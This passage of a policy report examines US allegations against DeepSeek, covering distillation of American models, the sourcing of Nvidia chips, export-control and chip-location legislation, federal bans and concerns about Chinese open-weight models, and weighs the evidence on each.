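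Policy groups have since pressed for a broader approach. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defined "adversarial distillation" to include bypassing a provider's contractual and geographic controls on behalf of a foreign adversary. Under that definition, a breach of terms could count as unauthorised access. American companies also train on rivals' output. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The Committee showed a probable breach of contract, but the claim that the conduct was "unlawful" in any stronger sense is still an untested legal argument.

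### Evidence since April 2025

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. DeepSeek's employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo concerned training for the "next generation" of R1, so the memo adds little about the original R1.

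Anthropic gave figures eleven days later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1 per cent, while MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. Still, 150,000 is substantial compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

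Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. They had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses, which matches what OpenAI had described. They had also asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign and named no DeepSeek model that had benefited.

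In the US government's most detailed accusation, a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since late 2024 and used the results to train R1 and V3. The advisory is the strongest official support for the Committee's finding about R1.

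Most of the American models that the agencies listed as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025. Of the listed models, only the older versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have been counting later updates, since DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025 and released several versions of V3.

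The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation, but they offered no cost estimate of their own. They wrote that the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this is a weaker claim than government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Even these agencies described the conduct as violating "terms of use", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

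The allegations have continued with newer models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carried a Reuters story that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, updated on 17 October, had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is now hard to doubt that DeepSeek distils American models, but how much it gains is less clear. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and noted that it cannot reproduce a whole model.

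### The 60,000 chips

At a hearing in April 2026, Moolenaar said that Chinese laboratories distil American models because "they don't have enough AI chips", Asia Times reported. Yet a year earlier the Committee had described DeepSeek as having at least 60,000 of them. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so a company can need both chips and distillation.

SemiAnalysis divided its estimate among four types of Nvidia chip, which Washington restricted at different times.

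| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | From early 2023 until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From early 2024 until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

High-Flyer was already buying chips in 2021, when the A100 was legal. The H800 was legal for only a few months, as NDTV noted. On 9 April 2025, a week before the Committee published its report, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. It has since changed its policy again. The Committee's phrase "currently restricted" was therefore accurate at publication, though the restriction on the H20s, which made up half of the chips, was only a week old.

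The type of chip doesn't prove whether DeepSeek obtained it legally. DeepSeek could have bought some of its H800s from smugglers after October 2023. The 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate are more suspicious, but the estimate was of chips DeepSeek had access to, and a Chinese company could rent H100s in a foreign data centre without importing any. The Committee recommended new controls on remote access, which suggests that it saw a gap in the rules. It published no invoices or shipping records to support the estimate.

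### What V3 needed

DeepSeek says it trained its models on far fewer chips. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, the company reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. That is about 57 days of continuous use of 3.4 per cent of the fleet that SemiAnalysis estimated. DeepSeek calculated its cost of under $6 million by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The R1 paper reports that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 more H800 hours, worth $294,000.

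A rough calculation makes the V3 figure believable. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this main stage, which means each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at standard 16-bit precision. That is an ordinary rate for a large training run, and DeepSeek did much of the work at a lower precision, which is faster. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overcome.

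The calculation shows that DeepSeek didn't need smuggled H100s to train V3, though it can't prove which chips the company used. The training run is also consistent with the larger estimate, because DeepSeek needed chips for failed experiments, research and answering millions of users as well. SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer.

### Singapore

The Committee's case for smuggling relies heavily on Nvidia's revenue from Singapore. The Committee notes that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell after the 2022 controls, while Singapore's rose from under 5 per cent. Yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The Committee says this "raises questions" about whether Chinese customers were diverting chips.

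Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 gives a simpler explanation. The company attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore because it counted sales by billing address, and many customers handle their invoices there but receive the goods elsewhere. The gap between billing and shipping would be the same whether those goods went to Taiwan, the United States or, through a smuggler, China, so it justifies little more than asking Nvidia for delivery records.

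The Committee also writes that Singapore charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". Prosecutors charged the men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers went to Malaysia and "might contain Nvidia chips", according to The Star's *Up to S$1mil bail offered to three men charged with fraud* (2025). The Committee cites a Reuters article whose headline attributes the link with Nvidia to the media.

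The case has grown since then. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes allegations against four people and four companies over purchases from Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. The charges now include money laundering, and police have frozen a house worth about S$55 million. The statement mentions neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia.

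*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that one of the defendants, Alan Wei, and the three companies he used to run are contesting all the charges. Their pre-trial conferences were scheduled for 14 August 2026, and all the cases were pending in July. The prosecution may yet reveal where the servers ended up. So far it supports a suspicion that dealers disguised the buyers of restricted equipment, but it has not identified DeepSeek as one of those buyers.

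### Later allegations and Nvidia's replies

US officials have since made more direct accusations. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had said earlier, when the Committee published its report, that it followed the government's directions on what it could sell and where.

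In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, newer chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The official would not explain how the government knew. Nvidia had earlier called a press report about smuggled Blackwells "farfetched", but promised to pursue any tip. If the official was right, DeepSeek broke the controls in a way the Committee had only suspected. But the claim is about a model that came long after R1, and the government has published no evidence that outsiders could check.

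### Nvidia's help and the Chinese military

On 28 January, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). Citing internal Nvidia documents, he argued that Nvidia's "extensive technical support" had enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier of AI with inferior chips. He wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and quoted an internal report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours.

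Both the phrase and the number appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, so Nvidia's employees may simply have been passing on a customer's public results. Moolenaar's letter doesn't describe what advice they gave or estimate how much it helped, though the documents may contain more than he quoted. He acknowledged that DeepSeek wasn't on any American blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia said the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve its own products.

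The letter also covers military use, which the Committee had not documented in April 2025. Moolenaar cited an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese procurement records and state media. According to his summary, military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners had begun using DeepSeek's models, and the armed forces were testing them for command and intelligence work. Police agencies were reportedly adding them to surveillance systems. The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records and had "willingly" supported Chinese military and intelligence operations.

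The procurement records are good evidence that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA, because a contractor can install the open weights without the company's help. Moolenaar nevertheless used the example to argue for strict limits on sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and asked Lutnick to stop prohibited users from gaining "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek". He had described access to DeepSeek's software, which the PLA can run on any suitable chips it already has.

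## The recommendations and what the government did

The Committee got much of what it wanted on government use of DeepSeek. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Congress and the executive branch barred the company from most federal computer systems. But most of the recommendations were about chips, and the government loosened its chip restrictions instead, making it possible for Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China.

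### Which measures follow from which finding

Eight of the Committee's ten measures on export controls and Chinese AI models concern chips or export rules.

| Finding | Measures that address it |
|---|---|
| User data | A ban on Chinese AI models in federal purchasing and on government devices |
| Censorship | The same ban, which protects only government users |
| Copying | Security standards to help American developers resist distillation and theft |
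| Chips | More money for BIS; wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; controls on remote access; export definitions based on what a model can do; whistleblower rewards; tracking of end users; closer scrutiny of places such as Singapore; location checks built into chips |

The ban on government devices follows most directly from the evidence, because the app stores users' chats in China. But the Committee justifies the ban by citing China's "strategy to capture AI market share with low-cost, open-source models". A federal purchasing ban would do little to counter that strategy, because most customers for these models are not federal agencies. The Committee warns that millions of Americans use DeepSeek, but none of its measures would protect them. It proposes neither a privacy law nor a forced sale of the app like the one Congress required of TikTok in 2024.

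The Committee's call to control the H20 doesn't follow from its evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia had sold that chip to China legally and better enforcement wouldn't have stopped those sales. The argument for controlling the H20 is instead that the legal limit was too generous, which is reasonable because the chip is good at running models for large numbers of users.

Whistleblower rewards, end-user tracking and location checks address smuggling, and they make sense if smuggling is common, whether or not DeepSeek took part. The proposal on remote access is much broader. It covers both data centres and "models trained with the use of US-origin GPUs", which would include nearly every leading American model.

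The Committee's second set of recommendations, on "strategic surprise", doesn't depend on any of the four findings. It responds to DeepSeek having surprised Washington, however it did so. The Committee asks agencies to track China's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), including the researchers, data centres and energy projects that matter most to it. The Committee also wants war games and contingency plans. It would make the head of the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews sensitive exports, a Senate-confirmed official with the rank of an under secretary.

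### Did DeepSeek copy or innovate?

If DeepSeek succeeded by copying American models and smuggling American chips, the remedy is enforcement. If it succeeded mainly through its own engineers' work, stricter controls will achieve less, and the United States has to plan for strong Chinese models even if it enforces every rule. The Committee's findings favour the first explanation, but the Committee partly allows for the second in its advice on strategic surprise.

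Research on DeepSeek's staff supports the concession. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published on 21 April 2025, five days after the Committee's report, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of people who had written the company's five main papers. They used OpenAlex, a public index of academic work that records authors' institutions. Of 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, but 31 of those stayed for just a year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that export controls and investment in computing could not by themselves meet the challenge posed by this talent.

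An index like OpenAlex can mix up people who share a name, and the study's results suggest that it did, though the study doesn't discuss the problem. Its list of American institutions includes a children's hospital and a cancer centre. It also counts Liang Wenfeng among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known for a career spent in China. Such errors tend to give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the share who trained entirely in China may be higher than 55 per cent. They also make the study's citation counts unreliable, along with its finding that DeepSeek's core team had a higher median than the team behind OpenAI's first reasoning model.

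Even with perfect data, the study could show only that DeepSeek had capable researchers, not how they built R1. Capable researchers can also distil a competitor's model, and they still need chips. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. That is good evidence that the controls slow DeepSeek down, and Liang had no reason to praise American policy.

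So copying and innovation are partly a false choice. The larger gap in the Committee's advice is that it contains nothing about attracting or keeping foreign researchers, which Zegart and Johnston consider essential. Broad measures against China could also discourage Chinese scientists from studying or staying in America, which would help Chinese companies recruit them.

### Chip policy after the report

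The H20 recommendation was out of date when the Committee published it on 16 April 2025, because Nvidia had disclosed the new licence requirement the day before. The policy lasted until July, when Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, performing about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, compared with about 148 trillion. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but now they would judge each application individually. The rule requires independent testing in the United States and limits shipments to China to half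 the volume sold to American customers. Exporters must also show that the sales won't leave American buyers short.

Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund Nvidia's research. But if Liang was right that a chip shortage held DeepSeek back, the H200 rule relieves the shortage the Committee wanted to maintain. About two weeks after BIS announced the rule, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about the H200.

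The administration has also delayed adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a step that would require exporters to get a licence before sending it American goods. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, according to a Reuters report that Aaj TV carried in June 2026 as *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms*. The administration held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, so the delay doesn't seem to reflect doubts about the evidence. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, according to the Miami Herald, and had added no companies to the list since October.

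Congress took up several of the other proposals. American export law covers shipping a chip, but it is unclear whether it covers renting out computing time on one. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS require licences for such rentals. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports.

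The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among its House sponsors, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away:

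200,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 500 km

A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, so the Committee also wanted controls on remote access. The check also has a commercial cost. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions or "backdoors". Nvidia denied that they did.

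Any of these bills that have not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Bans on government use

The campaign to remove DeepSeek from government devices began before the Committee's report. In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data, LexBlog reported. The Committee's report, published two months later, contained no such evidence. By then the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had proposed bans on Chinese AI models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to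 Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

The Senate's bill had a drafting problem. It covered the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer "or an entity owned by High Flyer", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. But High-Flyer didn't own DeepSeek, which Liang controlled through a separate partnership. If DeepSeek replaced its app with a renamed one, it could argue that the ban did not apply.

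Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, in June 2025. It would have the government list AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and keep them out of federal agencies, with some exceptions. The bill is the closest match to the Committee's tenth recommendation. It was still not law on 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar described what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

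Congress passed narrower bans in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. One required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer. Another barred the DeepSeek application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate. A summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists exceptions for national security and research that apply if agencies reduce the risks. Most civilian agencies still had no common rule, though some, including the Commerce Department, had blocked DeepSeek on their own.

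### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security filled this gap with an exclusion and removal order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law created a council to review suppliers that might endanger national security. After the council makes a recommendation, the department can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The first order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

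The DeepSeek order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately and to remove any products they already have. There are 102 civilian agencies, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order does not cover their national security systems. It can also bind private companies, because a standard contract clause forbids contractors from supplying or using products that an applicable order prohibits, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains.

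Its most uncertain provision covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the order does not define. The phrase clearly covers a chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, and it probably covers an American company's product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek has also used R1's outputs to train smaller versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and it is less clear whether the phrase covers products that other developers have built on those. A broad reading could even include ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, pointed out how hard these third-party uses are to track.

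Agencies can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as a mission they couldn't otherwise carry out. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes a deadline of 60 days from the order's issuance. That deadline, counted from 24 July, passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) instead dates the homeland security secretary's letter to 26 June and says agencies must apply 60 days in advance.

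The secretary, Markwayne Mullin, justified the order on data and security grounds, citing DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese state's powers over private companies, the tracking of users' devices and flaws in the iPhone app. He also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". He described DeepSeek as a privately owned company. Johnson observed that some of the privacy risks Mullin listed could also apply to American models.

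According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, NowSecure's study of the iPhone app and a House select committee report, which is almost certainly "DeepSeek Unmasked". The government therefore drew on the Committee's work, but the three sources are not independent, because the Committee relied on the privacy policy and NowSecure. The order gives the data finding official backing but adds little public evidence for it. The council may have seen classified material that provides more evidence.

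The immediate effect was probably small, because there was no public sign that civilian agencies had been using DeepSeek's models in their operations. Private use remains legal.

China's government objected on the day the order appeared in the Federal Register. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm to China, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*.

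The charge of overstretching is weak against a rule about the government's own computers. Any government may choose its suppliers, and China has pushed its own agencies to replace foreign technology. The complaint about discrimination is stronger. If the danger is Chinese law, the order should cover every Chinese developer, but it names only DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act would remove that inconsistency by treating all Chinese models alike. If the concern is insecure software, a security standard for all suppliers would deal with it better.

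### From the app to open weights

The Committee's concerns have broadened since April 2025. The title of a later report, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", refers to China both buying and stealing American technology. In April 2026 the Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and published their report in November.

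The two committees found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance. Their first set of recommendations is to build one. "DeepSeek Unmasked" had put export controls first and said little about why anyone would choose a Chinese model.

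The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee compare these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two committees argue that models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

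The committees are right that models are hard to trace, but their comparison with phone networks is weaker on dependence. A phone network needs continuing support from its supplier, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. Many products can also switch models without replacing hardware, though the committees say this can take months of work. Their concern about dependence is stronger for future versions, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

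Defenders of open models point out that local copies don't have to send anything to China, so an order that treats them like the app needs another justification. Mullin's reference to malware provides only part of one. In the file format DeepSeek normally uses, weights can't run as a program, though the software around them can contain malicious code. The better argument is that the weaknesses CAISI and CrowdStrike found in how DeepSeek's models behave remain when someone runs them locally. A bank using such a model to write software has more reason to worry than a company using it to sort restaurant reviews.

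The joint report also describes dangers that have little to do with which models American companies choose. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model performed comparably to Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding DoorDash to use Chinese models would not have stopped that attacker. The committees' proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences would be more useful to a bank facing such an attack.
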